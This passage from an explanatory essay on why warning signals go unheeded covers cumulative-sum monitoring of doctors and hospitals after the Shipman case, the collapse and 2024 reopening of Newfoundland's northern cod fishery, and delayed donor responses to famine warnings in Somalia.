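| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The second reading adds 1.24 − 0.5 = 0.74 to the total, S. The third is above the baseline by less than the allowance, so the total falls. From the eighth reading on, every reading raises the total, and S passes 5 at the twelfth. No z reaches 3, so a single-reading alarm would not have gone off. The highest reading in the table, the fourth, came before anything had changed.

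When the average rises by one standard deviation, the single-reading alarm takes about 44 readings to fire on average, and the cumulative sum chart takes about 10. With monthly readings, that is more than three and a half years against ten months. For a rise of half a standard deviation, they take about 155 and 38 readings. The cumulative sum chart also gives fewer false alarms, about one every 465 readings against one every 370. The single-reading alarm is slightly quicker only for big jumps (2.0 readings against 2.6 for a rise of three standard deviations), and many organisations run both.

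These averages apply when readings are independent, the baseline is known and the change is a sudden step to a new level. A slow drift would take longer to detect with either method.

If ten murders a year brought the deaths among Shipman's patients to exactly 50 every year, the single-reading alarm would never go off. The cumulative sum would grow by about 1.1 a year and set off its alarm in the fifth year, but only after 50 murders.

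A fair chart also has to allow for how ill the patients were. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, gives a version that scores each patient by the expected risk of death, p. To test whether the odds of death have doubled, the chart adds the logarithm of 2/(1 + p) when a patient dies and the logarithm of 1/(1 + p) when one survives. A death adds 0.64 if the patient's risk was 5 per cent, but only 0.29 if it was 50 per cent. Each survival lowers the total, and lowers it more if the patient's risk was higher, so surgeons don't look bad just for taking on hard cases.

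### How a moving baseline hides growth

Both kinds of alarm depend on a fixed baseline. Suppose an organisation records 100 harmful incidents a month, and the number grows by 1.5 per cent every month. Its alarm fires when a month's count is more than 20 per cent above the average of the previous 12 months, but that average rises along with the incidents.

With steady growth of 1.5 per cent a month, last month's count was this month's divided by 1.015, the count before that was this month's divided by 1.015², and so on. The average of the previous twelve counts is 0.909 of the current one. Each month's count is therefore 10 per cent above the average (1/0.909 = 1.10), which is below the 20 per cent threshold, so the alarm never fires. The number of incidents doubles in about 47 months and quadruples in less than eight years. If the organisation had kept the original 100 as its baseline, the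 same rule would have set off the alarm in month 13.

The moving alarm would go off only if the level grew by at least about 2.9 per cent a month, fast enough to double every two years. Slower growth would go unnoticed however long it lasted. Perfect records would not help, because the formula itself shifts the baseline.

A 12-month moving average smooths out the seasons, and an old baseline becomes unfair if a hospital starts to treat sicker patients. But an organisation can adjust for both and still keep its original baseline, or it can compare itself with others, as Bristol should have done. A cumulative sum chart helps somewhat even with a bad baseline, because a constant 10 per cent excess will accumulate if it is larger than the allowance k.

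### When the charts would have caught Shipman

Spiegelhalter and three other researchers applied a risk-adjusted cumulative sum chart to Shipman's record. Spiegelhalter and Best report that it would have signalled at the end of 1985, nearly 13 years before his arrest. The next victim, found dead in January 1986, was the 65th, and at least 150 of the confirmed victims died after the chart would have signalled. The chart might have worked this early only in theory, because nobody had the figures to put on it.

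The Shipman Inquiry then commissioned a more realistic test from Paul Aylin and colleagues at Imperial College London. They linked the death register to patient lists, which was possible only from 1993. Their study, *Following Shipman* (2003), covered 1,009 GPs in five areas of England over seven years.

*Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003) reports that in the early 1990s Shipman had about ten more deaths a year than expected, which put him about 1.7 standard deviations above the baseline. By 1998 he had nearly 40 extra deaths and was 6.6 standard deviations above it. The 1998 excess is obvious without clever statistics, but the earlier one is unremarkable because, in any year, chance alone would put about 45 of the 1,009 doctors that far above the baseline.

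When Aylin and colleagues set an alarm to detect a rise of two standard deviations, it flagged Shipman and 32 other doctors. An alarm set for a rise of four standard deviations flagged Shipman and 11 others. Investigators looked into those 11 and found that many of their patients had died in care homes, which probably explained the figures. Shipman wasn't the most extreme case, so an investigation that started at the top of the list would have started with the wrong doctor.

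The alarm that flagged 33 doctors had an estimated 97 per cent chance of detecting a doctor whose patients' death rate had truly risen by the amount it was designed to detect. But if only one of the 33 was a murderer, the other 32 alarms, or 97 per cent, were false. Even an alarm this sensitive can be mostly false because murderous doctors are extremely rare.

### Watching thousands of doctors

England and Wales had about 27,000 GPs. If each had one reading a year, a chart that gives a false alarm every 465 readings would produce about 58 false alarms a year. Roughly half would flag doctors with unusually few deaths. The other 29 or so would wrongly put doctors under suspicion because unusually many of their patients had died.

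Raising the limit h reduces false alarms but makes the chart slower to signal. For the doctor with exactly 50 deaths every year, raising h from 5 to 10 delays the signal from the fifth year to the tenth, and another 50 lives are lost. If chance were the only source of noise, the same change would cut false alarms from one in 465 readings to about one in 70,000, by a standard approximation. That is less than one a year among all 27,000 doctors.

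Doctors' death rates also differ for innocent reasons, and those differences persist. In the Imperial study, death rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors even after adjustment for patients' ages. A GP who looks after a large nursing home has extra deaths every year, and a cumulative sum adds them up just as it would murders, so waiting longer does not help with this kind of false alarm. Aylin and colleagues widened the expected variation to allow for unmeasured differences between patients, and set their limits to account for the number of doctors, but they still flagged 33 doctors. At the same rates, a national system would have flagged roughly 860 innocent doctors over seven years with the more sensitive setting and 290 with the less sensitive one.

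Whether that is too many alarms depends on what happens after each one. Spiegelhalter and Best wanted to use the charts for screening, then investigate cautiously in stages. Checking whether a doctor covers a nursing home is quick and harms nobody. Secret murder inquiries into several hundred doctors could be slow and harmful, and after enough false alarms investigators might stop taking them seriously.

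The choice of what to group together matters as much as the limit. Shipman's extra deaths in 1998 stand out when someone counts them by doctor, but they are too few to notice among the more than half a million deaths in England and Wales that year. (Similarly, a pattern in small AI incidents may show up only when someone groups them by model or by type of harm.) In 2004 the health service began registering patients with practices instead of individual doctors, which mixed each GP's figures with those of colleagues. In simulations of a doctor killing ten patients a year, the chance of detection within seven years was 82 to 97 per cent with figures for individual GPs and 41 to 75 per cent with figures for practices. A murderer who knew about the monitoring could also move to a new practice before the total built up.

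### What the health service adopted

Smith recommended in 2004 that the Department of Health develop a national system for monitoring deaths among GPs' patients. No such system seems to have followed. The inquiry's other main remedy, closer scrutiny of individual deaths, took two decades to introduce. Since September 2024, an independent medical examiner has had to review every death in England and Wales that a coroner does not investigate.

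Hospitals adopted cumulative sum charts much sooner. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a system run from Imperial College that monitors deaths for 122 types of diagnosis and procedure at about 135 hospital trusts (the bodies that run hospitals), which makes roughly 16,500 combinations of type and trust. According to *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, the regulator, the Care Quality Commission, can ask a trust to investigate after an alert, and a panel of clinicians and analysts then reviews the trust's reply.

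The best-known success is Mid Staffordshire, a trust where poor care became a national scandal. Imperial College London's *Improving the safety and quality of healthcare delivery using routine data* counts seven alerts about high mortality there, four of them from Imperial, before the regulator at the time opened its investigation. The university wrote this account to show the impact of its research, so it has an interest in claiming credit, but the count comes from the regulator's report. The number of alerts suggests that the first few were not enough to prompt an investigation.

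Children's heart units now use these charts too. The CQC reports that between 2012 and 2015, 30-day survival after heart surgery at Bristol was similar to that at the other specialist centres. Much else had changed since 1995, so it is hard to say how much the charts contributed.

The newest system, which covers maternity units, looks most like a trigger. In its launch announcement, *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025), NHS England promises that the signals will be visible from the hospital up to national level. The system's chart counts stillbirths and newborn deaths among babies carried to term because, NHS England says, these deaths are more likely than most to result from poor care. NHS England's *Annex 3* (2025), a guide to reading the chart, sets an amber signal at 95 per cent confidence that the rate has doubled from the national level, and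 a red one at 99 per cent. After either signal, the unit's leadership team should carry out a safety check. Hospital executives are also instructed to use public board meetings to raise safety issues that the system identifies, so a unit would find it harder than Bristol did to keep the figures among colleagues.

The chart returns to zero after a red signal so that it can detect the next rise. NHS England warns that the reset doesn't mean anyone has fixed the problem, though a manager could easily read it that way.

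Digital Health's *NHS maternity dashboard launched to prevent tragedies* reports that the system would have signalled at East Kent, Shrewsbury and Telford, Leeds and Nottingham, all units already known to have had serious failures. That is encouraging, but judging the system also requires knowing how many sound units would have signalled over the same years.

Even a good signal helps only if someone is willing to act on it. In September 2026 a public inquiry reported on the hospital where Lucy Letby, a nurse convicted of murdering babies, had worked. The inquiry concluded that three babies might have survived if managers and doctors had acted on concerns about her, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Ministers vow sweeping NHS changes after 'devastating' report on Lucy Letby hospital* (2026).

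## The collapse of Newfoundland's cod

Canada's fisheries department regularly estimated the size of the northern cod stock and could limit the catch so, unlike anyone in Shipman's case, it had both the figures and the authority to act on them. It still did not close the fishery until July 1992, when the total weight of spawning fish was about 6 per cent of what it had been thirty years earlier.

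Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a background paper for Canada's parliament, puts the annual catch at about 250,000 tonnes in the century before 1950. In the 1950s powerful trawlers, most of them European, began fishing the deep offshore waters where cod gather to spawn. The catch peaked in 1968 at about 800,000 tonnes, of which Canadian boats took only about 120,000 (Baird, Bishop and Murphy, *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*). By 1978 it had fallen to 139,000 tonnes.

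In 1977 Canada claimed control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles and excluded most of the foreign boats. The stock began to recover, and Canadian companies borrowed heavily to build vessels and processing plants. The quota rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984. In 1982 a federal task force predicted that Canada's share alone would reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987.

In early 1989 government scientists announced that the stock was much smaller than they had thought. Ministers lowered the quota in steps, to 120,000 tonnes by February 1992. That year scientists estimated the spawning stock at between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, down from about 400,000 four years earlier and 1.6 million in the early 1960s. In July the government announced a two-year moratorium, which lasted 32 years. It put about 30,000 people out of work, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*.

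### Why the catch rate misled

Scientists in the 1980s estimated the stock from two main indicators. One was an annual research survey, in which a government vessel trawled across the whole area. The other was the commercial catch rate, the amount of fish that trawlers caught for a given amount of fishing. Catch rates are cheap to collect and cover far more fishing than any survey, but skippers go where the fish are instead of sampling the sea evenly.

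Fisheries scientists often describe the relation like this:

catch rate = q × N^b

N is the number of fish, q is the efficiency of the boats, and b describes how closely the catch rate follows the stock. If b is 1, halving the stock halves the catch rate. If b is below 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock, typically because the remaining fish gather in a few places and the boats follow them.

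Suppose b is 0.5, so that the catch rate varies with the square root of the stock. When the stock falls to a quarter of its old size, the catch rate falls only to √0.25, or half, of its old level. A manager who assumed that b was 1 would think there were twice as many fish as there were. If better sonar and bigger nets had also doubled q in the meantime, the catch rate would not have fallen at all.

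A value of 0.5 is somewhat extreme. In 2001, Shelton Harley, Ransom Myers and Alistair Dunn compared 297 series of catch rates with independent surveys and found typical values of b between 0.64 and 0.75. If b is 0.7, a 75 per cent fall in the stock would reduce the catch rate by 62 per cent, which is still misleading but harder to overlook.

Northern cod thinned out in the way this mechanism requires. In *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, Hutchings (1996) sorted the research survey's hauls by weight. Between 1981 and 1992, the share of poor hauls, under 100 kilograms, rose from 76 to 97 per cent, and the share of middling ones fell from 22 to 2 per cent. But the share of very rich hauls, over 500 kilograms, stayed at about 1.5 per cent until 1992, and then these hauls disappeared. A trawler that could find the dense patches that produced them would have had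 good fishing almost until the collapse.

The commercial catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. This partly reflected real growth in the stock, which later estimates show growing about two and a half times from its low point in the mid-1970s to 1984. Baird and colleagues, who worked on the assessments, attribute part of the rest to a more efficient fleet. The research survey always gave a lower estimate of the stock than the catch rate did, and the scientists usually chose a figure midway between the two. Baird and colleagues concede that the scientists had no justification for giving more weight to one than to the other.

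Then in 1986 the survey found far more cod than in the two previous years. The stock could not have grown that fast, but the water had been unusually cold in 1984 and 1985, so the scientists had some reason to think those two surveys had missed fish. Partly on the strength of the 1986 survey, they put the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes. By 1990 they had cut that estimate to about 60 per cent of the original figure. The department's policy was to let boats take about 16 per cent of the fishable stock each year. The 1986 quota was about 18 per cent of the stock as first estimated, but 30 per cent of the revised estimate.

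Researchers disagree about how much reliance on catch rates contributed to the collapse. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, re-estimated the historical stock from the research surveys alone. Catch rates had inflated the official estimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that a wrong assumption about b was a significant factor in the collapse. The 1986 data fit this view, because that year people were misled by the survey, which was supposed to be a better indicator than the catch rate.

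### What the inshore fishers saw

Inshore fishers worked from small boats with traps and gillnets, and had to wait for the cod to come to them in summer. They were less able to follow the last dense patches, so they were better placed to notice the stock thinning. Their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, while the offshore catch rose from 117,000 to 179,000. In a 1986 report for the inshore fishers' association, the biologists Derek Keats, Donald Steele and John Green argued that the department was overestimating the stock.

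Hutchings and Ferguson (2000), in *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics*, later reconstructed what these fishers had experienced. Between 1980 and 1991 the catch rate fell by about 40 per cent for traps and 75 per cent for gillnets. The fishers responded by fishing harder and keeping smaller fish, and more of the catch went unreported.

The warning was less clear than retellings can make it sound. Cold water might have kept cod away from the coast in the bad years. The inshore fleet also competed with the trawlers for quota, which gave officials a reason to discount its complaints. By 1990 the inshore catch had returned to its 1982 level of 113,000 tonnes, which would have reassured anyone who didn't consider how much harder people were fishing.

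### Quotas above the advice

Until 1988 quotas were too high mainly because the scientific advice was too optimistic. After that, ministers had better advice and did not follow it. In January 1989 scientists calculated that the department's own policy implied a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The minister set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, intending to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size".

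In March 1990, an independent panel led by Leslie Harris called for an immediate cut in fishing. The minister accepted its basic principles but refused a further cut in that year's quota of about 199,000 tonnes. The 1991 quota of 190,000 tonnes hardly limited anyone, since boats caught only about 150,000 tonnes and the inshore fleet caught about half its allowance.

Halving the quota was politically difficult. Emery estimates that the fishery supported 31,000 jobs, directly and indirectly. The cut would have eliminated many of them at once, and the scientists asking for it had just admitted that their previous estimate was badly wrong.

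There is also some doubt about how gradual the collapse was. Hutchings argues that the stock declined steadily and that overfishing was the only significant cause. But Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates, using the department's current model, that deaths from causes other than fishing jumped around 1992 to 1994 to a rate that would kill about 92 per cent of the older fish in a year. The water was extremely cold at the time, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991.

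If the model is right, the last part of the collapse was sudden, and scientists might not have predicted it even with perfect records from the 1980s. However, a model can count unreported catches as natural deaths, and Hutchings and Ferguson found that misreporting was increasing. Either way, heavy fishing had made the stock smaller before the bad years came.

### Shifting baseline syndrome

In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the biologist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks at the start of its careers as the baseline and measures only the loss since then. As the baseline shifts from one generation to the next, the profession gradually accepts the disappearance of a species.

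Pauly's remedy was to treat old anecdotes as data. In the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, for instance, a colleague's grandfather complained in the 1920s about bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets, because there was no market for them. Pauly's one-page essay did not test the idea.

Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested this idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common there. This is good evidence that knowledge gets lost between generations, though older fishers may exaggerate their best day.

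Sarah Papworth and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that many supposed cases of shifting baselines lack evidence either of the real change or of what people believed about it. They also distinguished two kinds of forgetting. People can forget conditions they once knew, as Twitter users seem to do with the weather, or a new generation may never learn of them. Pauly described the second kind, which better memory would not prevent.

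Written records can help researchers estimate how much a fishery has lost. *The history of ocean resources* (2005) used nineteenth-century fishing logs to estimate that a neighbouring cod stock, on the Scotian Shelf, weighed 1.26 million tonnes in 1852, compared with less than 50,000 tonnes at the time of the study. Hakai Magazine describes a reconstruction of 500 years of northern cod catches. The reconstruction's model suggests that with cautious management after 1977, the fishery could have produced about 200,000 tonnes a year indefinitely.

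The assessments of the 1980s also had a shortened baseline. Scientists used catch rates only from 1978 on, because the earlier data were unreliable and the fleet had changed. This was a reasonable technical decision, but it started the series just after the stock's low point of the mid-1970s, so almost any later year looked like a success by comparison.

### Cutting the catch by formula

A harvest control rule is a formula, agreed in advance, that sets the permitted catch from the estimated size of the stock. When the stock falls below a set level, the rule cuts the catch and usually also reduces the share of the stock that may be caught. The policy for northern cod in the 1980s allowed roughly the same share whether the stock was large or small.

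Canada's 2009 policy on fisheries contains a default rule of this kind. It starts from B_MSY, the stock size that gives the largest catch a fishery can sustain. Above 80 per cent of B_MSY the stock is in the "healthy zone", and boats may fish at the full rate. Below 40 per cent it is in the "critical zone", and the rate falls to zero. In the "cautious zone" between them, the rate falls in a straight line:

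permitted rate = full rate × (B − 0.4 × B_MSY) / (0.4 × B_MSY)

If a stock has a B_MSY of 1 million tonnes and a full rate of 20 per cent a year, boats may catch 160,000 tonnes when the stock is at 800,000. At 600,000 the rate halves to 10 per cent, so they may catch 60,000. At 500,000 they may catch 25,000, and at 400,000 nothing. When the stock falls by a quarter, from 800,000 to 600,000 tonnes, the permitted catch falls by more than 60 per cent without the minister having to declare a crisis first.

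The best evidence that such rules work comes from *Identifying management actions that promote sustainable fisheries* (2021), by Michael Melnychuk and colleagues. They compiled the management histories of 288 fisheries worldwide and found that harvest control rules helped reduce overfishing and rebuild stocks. Formal rebuilding plans for depleted stocks had the largest effect, and the benefits grew as managers adopted more measures.

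The study was observational, and countries that write harvest control rules also tend to survey their fish often and police their boats. Managers may also adopt a rule at the same time as other reforms. The researchers tried to separate these effects by following each stock over time, but they could not rule out every change that coincided with a rule. All 288 fisheries also had formal stock assessments, whereas many of the world's fisheries have no reliable estimate to put into a formula.

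A rule may also come so late that it does little good for years. The rebuilding plan for the cod stock off Newfoundland's south coast includes such a rule, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Subdivision 3Ps Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2025* (2026), but *South Coast Cod Stock Deep in Critical Zone* (Ardis, 2026) reports that the stock was still deep in the critical zone in November 2026.

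### The reopening of 2024

Northern cod has the zones but still no rule of its own that sets the catch in each. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Terms of Reference* for a scientific review in October 2023, the stock was below its lower limit that year, and the department was writing the rebuilding plan that the law requires in such cases. The review extended the model back from 1983 to 1954 and replaced the old limit, which had been roughly 40 per cent higher. The estimates of stock size since 1983 hardly changed, but under the new limit the stock had been out of the critical zone since 2016. The longer record thus lowered the standard, although Pauly's argument might suggest that it would raise it.

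The next assessment, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024), put the spawning stock at 342,000 tonnes, or 1.24 times the new limit, with a 22 per cent chance that it was still in the critical zone. The stock had a 62 per cent chance of shrinking by 2027 even if nobody fished.

Officials recommended keeping the small existing inshore fishery, at 13,000 tonnes. The minister, Diane Lebouthillier, instead reopened the commercial fishery at 18,000 tonnes and let the offshore fleet back in, according to FFAW-Unifor's *Federal Fisheries Minister Chose to Re-Open Northern Cod Commercial Fishery* (2024). FFAW-Unifor, the inshore fishers' union, was suing to stop the reopening, but its account rests on government documents. National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery* reports that political advisers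 in her office had argued that reopening would be "politically a victory". Officials had also told her that reopening would still comply with the Fisheries Act, according to Saving Seafood (2024), so she overrode their advice without breaking a rule.

The next minister more than doubled the quota, to 38,000 tonnes, in 2025. Noel Cadigan, who used to model the stock for the department, objected that its own guidelines call for fishing to be "progressively reduced" in the cautious zone (CFJC Today, *Scientists question Ottawa more than doubling cod catch in Newfoundland and Labrador*, 2025). In 2026 the quota rose again, to 59,000 tonnes.

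So far the stock has grown anyway. The 2026 assessment puts it at 542,000 tonnes, with a 70 per cent chance that it is in the healthy zone. Fishing killed only about 4 per cent of the older fish in 2025. The decline that scientists thought likely in 2024 has not happened, perhaps because warmer water and more capelin have helped the cod.

A binding formula might not have settled the argument, because the estimates are uncertain. With the stock estimated at 1.24 times the limit, the default rule would have allowed 24 per cent of the full fishing rate in 2024. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.72 to 2.12 times the limit, and across that range the same rule allows anything from no fishing to the full rate. Two years later the department had revised its estimate of the 2022 stock from 462,000 tonnes to 284,000. It also left out recent data from tagged fish, which conflicted with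 the surveys and catches for reasons nobody has yet explained.

The limit has also moved. In the 2026 assessment, the estimated weight of fish for 2024 is 338,000 tonnes, almost the same as before, but this is now 1.42 times the limit. Under the default rule, the lower limit would raise the permitted rate from 24 to 42 per cent of the full rate. Fisheries and Oceans Canada acknowledges that the stock's apparent status has tended to improve with each assessment by more than the amount of fish justifies. The limit depends on B_MSY, and the model can calculate a lower B_MSY when more cod die naturally or fish of a given age weigh less, so a stock can look healthier after becoming less productive.

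Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, wanted the department to hold the total catch at its 2025 level until the growth had lasted longer. It also objected that nobody fully monitors the recreational catch, which may amount to thousands of tonnes a year. The stock that now counts as healthy is about a third of the size Emery gives for the early 1960s, although the two figures come from different models and the sea may no longer support as many cod.

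## Famine warnings in Somalia in 2011, 2017 and 2022

Canada's fisheries department both estimated the cod stock and set the quota, but different institutions handle famine warnings and famine relief. The analysts who issue the warnings have no food or money to send, and most of the governments with money answer to voters on other continents. Somalia had severe droughts in 2010–11, 2016–17 and 2020–23. Analysts warned of famine each time, but the donor response varied, and only the first drought led to an official finding of famine.

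### How analysts measure hunger

The US government set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985 after famines in East and West Africa, including one in Ethiopia that killed about a million people, according to Save the Children's *What Is Famine*. Its analysts track rainfall, harvests, food prices and fighting, and project what is most likely to happen over the coming months. Somalia has two rainy seasons, April to June and October to December, so when one fails, analysts can expect a poor harvest months before families run out of food. Another useful indicator is how much grain a labourer can buy with a day's wage.

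The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) puts evidence of this kind on a common scale. It began in Somalia in 2004, and more than 30 countries now use it. In each country, a working group from the government, UN agencies and charities meets two to four times a year and agrees on a phase for each area: minimal (1), stressed (2), crisis (3), emergency (4) or famine (5). An area gets the most severe phase that affects at least 20 per cent of its people. The guidance calls for urgent action from phase 3 upwards.

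For famine, the IPC (2024) sets three conditions:

- at least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food
- at least 30 per cent of young children are acutely malnourished
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease (four in 10,000 among children under five).

When an area seems close to famine, a committee of independent experts reviews the evidence. The IPC can also project a famine, which means that famine is the most likely outcome, or report a "risk of famine", which means that famine could realistically happen if conditions turn out worse than expected. It leaves declaring famines to governments and international agencies.

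*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025) examined nearly 10,000 area assessments from 2017 to 2023 and found that the working groups tend to understate hunger, although donors often suspect them of exaggerating it because a higher phase attracts money. An unusual number of results fall just below the 20 per cent line for phase 3, whereas exaggeration would produce a cluster just above it. Judged by the average of the household indicators, the assessments missed about one in five acutely hungry people. That figure assumes that the average is the right standard, and the indicators often disagree. The cluster below the line does not depend on this assumption, and it suggests that groups in doubt tend to choose the phase that does not call for urgent action.

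### Why the famine threshold comes late

The death rate is usually the last of the three famine conditions to reach its threshold. In a drought, crops and animals die first. Families then sell what they own and eat less, children lose weight, and after some months measles, cholera and other diseases start to kill the weakest.

*Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013) estimated a range for the region's normal death rate, with a low end of 0.5 deaths per 10,000 people a day. If the rate in an area of a million people rises steadily from 0.5 to the threshold of 2 over six months, it averages 0.75 above normal. That is 75 extra deaths a day, or 75 × 180 = 13,500 before the rate reaches the threshold.

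Surveys add a delay because interviewers ask families about deaths over roughly the past three months. If the death rate is rising steadily, a three-month average trails it by about 45 days. By the time a survey shows a rate of 2, the true rate is nearly 2.4 and about 21,000 extra people have died, or 2 per cent of the population.

In the Bay region of Somalia, a July 2011 survey of families who both farmed and herded put their death rate at 1.1 per 10,000 people a day. An August survey put it at 2.2, and the UN declared famine there in September. Across the whole 2011 famine, an estimated 43 per cent of deaths came before an area met the criteria for famine, according to the Global Report on Food Crises' *Timely action saves lives and money* (2023). That would be about 110,000 people.

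The IPC accepts that any response to a famine declaration comes late. The strict standard keeps the word "famine" from losing its force, as it would if agencies used it every dry year. But Just Security's *Gaza's Famine Is Underway* argues that the data requirements are so rigorous that famines tend to be officially recognized only in retrospect. Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul amid delayed responses* reports that some researchers want the threshold to include earlier indicators, such as falling birth weights. These would give more lead time but probably also more false alarms.

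### Eleven months of warnings

FEWS NET and a UN unit that monitors food in Somalia began warning of the first drought in August 2010. In *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, Bailey (2012) counts 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings between then and the declaration of famine on 20 July 2011. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) adds that these included a specific famine warning issued in March 2011, four months before the declaration.

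Funding barely increased during those months. By 20 July donors had given $309 million to that year's UN appeal for Somalia. A month later the total was $625 million, so donors gave slightly more in the month after the declaration than in all the months before it.

Checchi and Robinson estimate that deaths rose above the normal level in October 2010, and that by May 2011 more than 20,000 extra people were dying each month. They put the total for the 19 months to April 2012 at about 258,000 extra deaths, or 4.6 per cent of the population of southern and central Somalia.

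The true figure could be much lower. Somalia has no register of deaths, so the researchers combined some 200 household surveys with a statistical model, then estimated how many people would have died anyway. Their preferred method bases that estimate on a scenario in which food stayed affordable and malnutrition did not set off epidemics. Two other methods gave about 164,000 and 196,000 excess deaths, and the full range of estimates is 143,000 to 273,000.

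### Why the warnings did not release money

Al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, controlled the areas where famine took hold. Under American law, aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if their supplies reached the group. Funding for southern and central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mainly because American aid declined. The United States partly relaxed its rules after the declaration of famine, so it could have relaxed them sooner. Bailey mentions the possibility that governments deliberately withheld aid to weaken al-Shabaab, but calls it unproven.

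Donors also tended to wait for evidence of harm, responding much more to deaths and malnutrition than to failed rains or high prices. One donor told Bailey that FEWS NET's February warning about the coming rains was "not useful to unlock resources". Malnutrition in much of Somalia was above emergency levels even in ordinary years, and an aid worker complained that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year". Because emergency conditions were normal, it was hard to see when they got worse, which is a kind of shifting baseline.

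The aid agencies made the problem worse by asking for too little. Seal and Bailey (2013) report in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* that the agencies did not raise their appeal before famine was declared because they thought doing so was politically unrealistic. Donors therefore could not tell from the size of the appeal that the situation was deteriorating.

The officials who controlled the money had little to gain from acting early. If an official funded aid for a famine that never came, colleagues could trace the waste to that decision, whereas blame for deaths after a delay fell on many donors. Success was hard to prove, because a crisis that early aid prevented looks much like one that analysts exaggerated. Politicians face the same incentive when voters give them no credit for disaster preparedness.

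The main rival explanation is al-Shabaab's conduct. In Tufts Now's *Unnatural Disaster*, the famine researcher Daniel Maxwell points out that the group expelled aid agencies or threatened them until they left. The UN's World Food Programme, the main supplier of food aid, pulled out of the area in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports that armed groups were taking its food. Al-Shabaab then banned it from returning. Even with more money in March 2011, the agencies might have struggled to deliver food.

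But this can't be the whole explanation. Médecins Sans Frontières, the Red Cross and several Islamic charities were still working in al-Shabaab's territory, with some restrictions, and could presumably have used more money. Donors were also slow to respond to the same drought in Kenya and Ethiopia, which al-Shabaab did not control. Donors' habits therefore seem enough to delay aid, and the war in Somalia made the delay much deadlier.

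### The droughts of 2017 and 2022

The rains failed again in late 2016, and in January 2017 analysts warned of famine. The World Peace Foundation (2025) lists this warning as a projection, while the Global Report on Food Crises calls it a risk of famine. This time donors expanded aid early, without waiting for a famine declaration. Refugees International's *We Were Warned* describes this as a "No Regret" approach, in which donors relied on the judgment of staff in the region. They provided about $1.1 billion in emergency funding that year.

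The next drought began in late 2020 and lasted through five failed rainy seasons. Somalia's government declared an emergency in November 2021. Yet by April 2022, when the IPC found a risk of famine, donors had provided only 4.4 per cent of the $1.5 billion that the UN sought for that year. In September the IPC projected famine in parts of Bay region. Donors eventually gave about $980 million in emergency funding in 2022.

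*Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) probably gives the best estimate of deaths for 2017. It estimates 79,600 deaths from January 2017 to June 2019. Warsame, Frison and Checchi (2023) had estimated 44,700 for 2017 and 2018. The newer study covers six more months and could use 496 surveys instead of 91, but its margin of error is very large.

The estimate of 43,000 excess deaths in 2022, from UNICEF's *New study finds that 43,000 “excess deaths” may have occurred in 2022*, is out of date. Ouchtar and colleagues now estimate 36,200 for that year and another 38,500 for 2023, when the news was that Somalia had avoided famine. The share of children among the dead is much less certain. UNICEF's *New study estimates that 71,000 drought-related “excess” deaths may have occurred* (2025) put it at about 40 per cent, while the 2026 paper, with the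 same total, puts it at 91 per cent. The researchers modelled child deaths separately from all deaths and warn that this may exaggerate the difference between age groups.

| | 2010–12 | 2017–19 | 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning of famine | March 2011 | January 2017 | April 2022 |
| Most severe official finding | Famine (July 2011) | Famine projected or at risk | Famine projected (September 2022) |
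| Money | $309 million before the declaration, $316 million in the next month | $1.1 billion in 2017 | $980 million in 2022 |
| Estimated deaths above normal | 258,000 | 79,600 | 71,100 |
| Range | 143,000 to 273,000 | 8,200 to 129,600 | 28,200 to 125,100 |

Donors learned from 2011 to respond to a forecast of famine, which comes months before a declaration. But they still seem to wait for the word "famine" before giving more. In 2016 and from 2018 to 2021, when nobody was forecasting famine, they gave only about half as much as in 2017 or 2022, although several hundred thousand people were in phase 4 each year.

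Some aid officials thought a formal famine declaration still mattered too much. Edwards (2023) reports in *Are slow famine declarations costing lives* that many were calling for one in February 2023 to bring in more money. Others, including a senior figure at the World Food Programme, objected that the process was too slow and complex. The IPC did not classify any area as in famine.

### Did earlier aid save lives?

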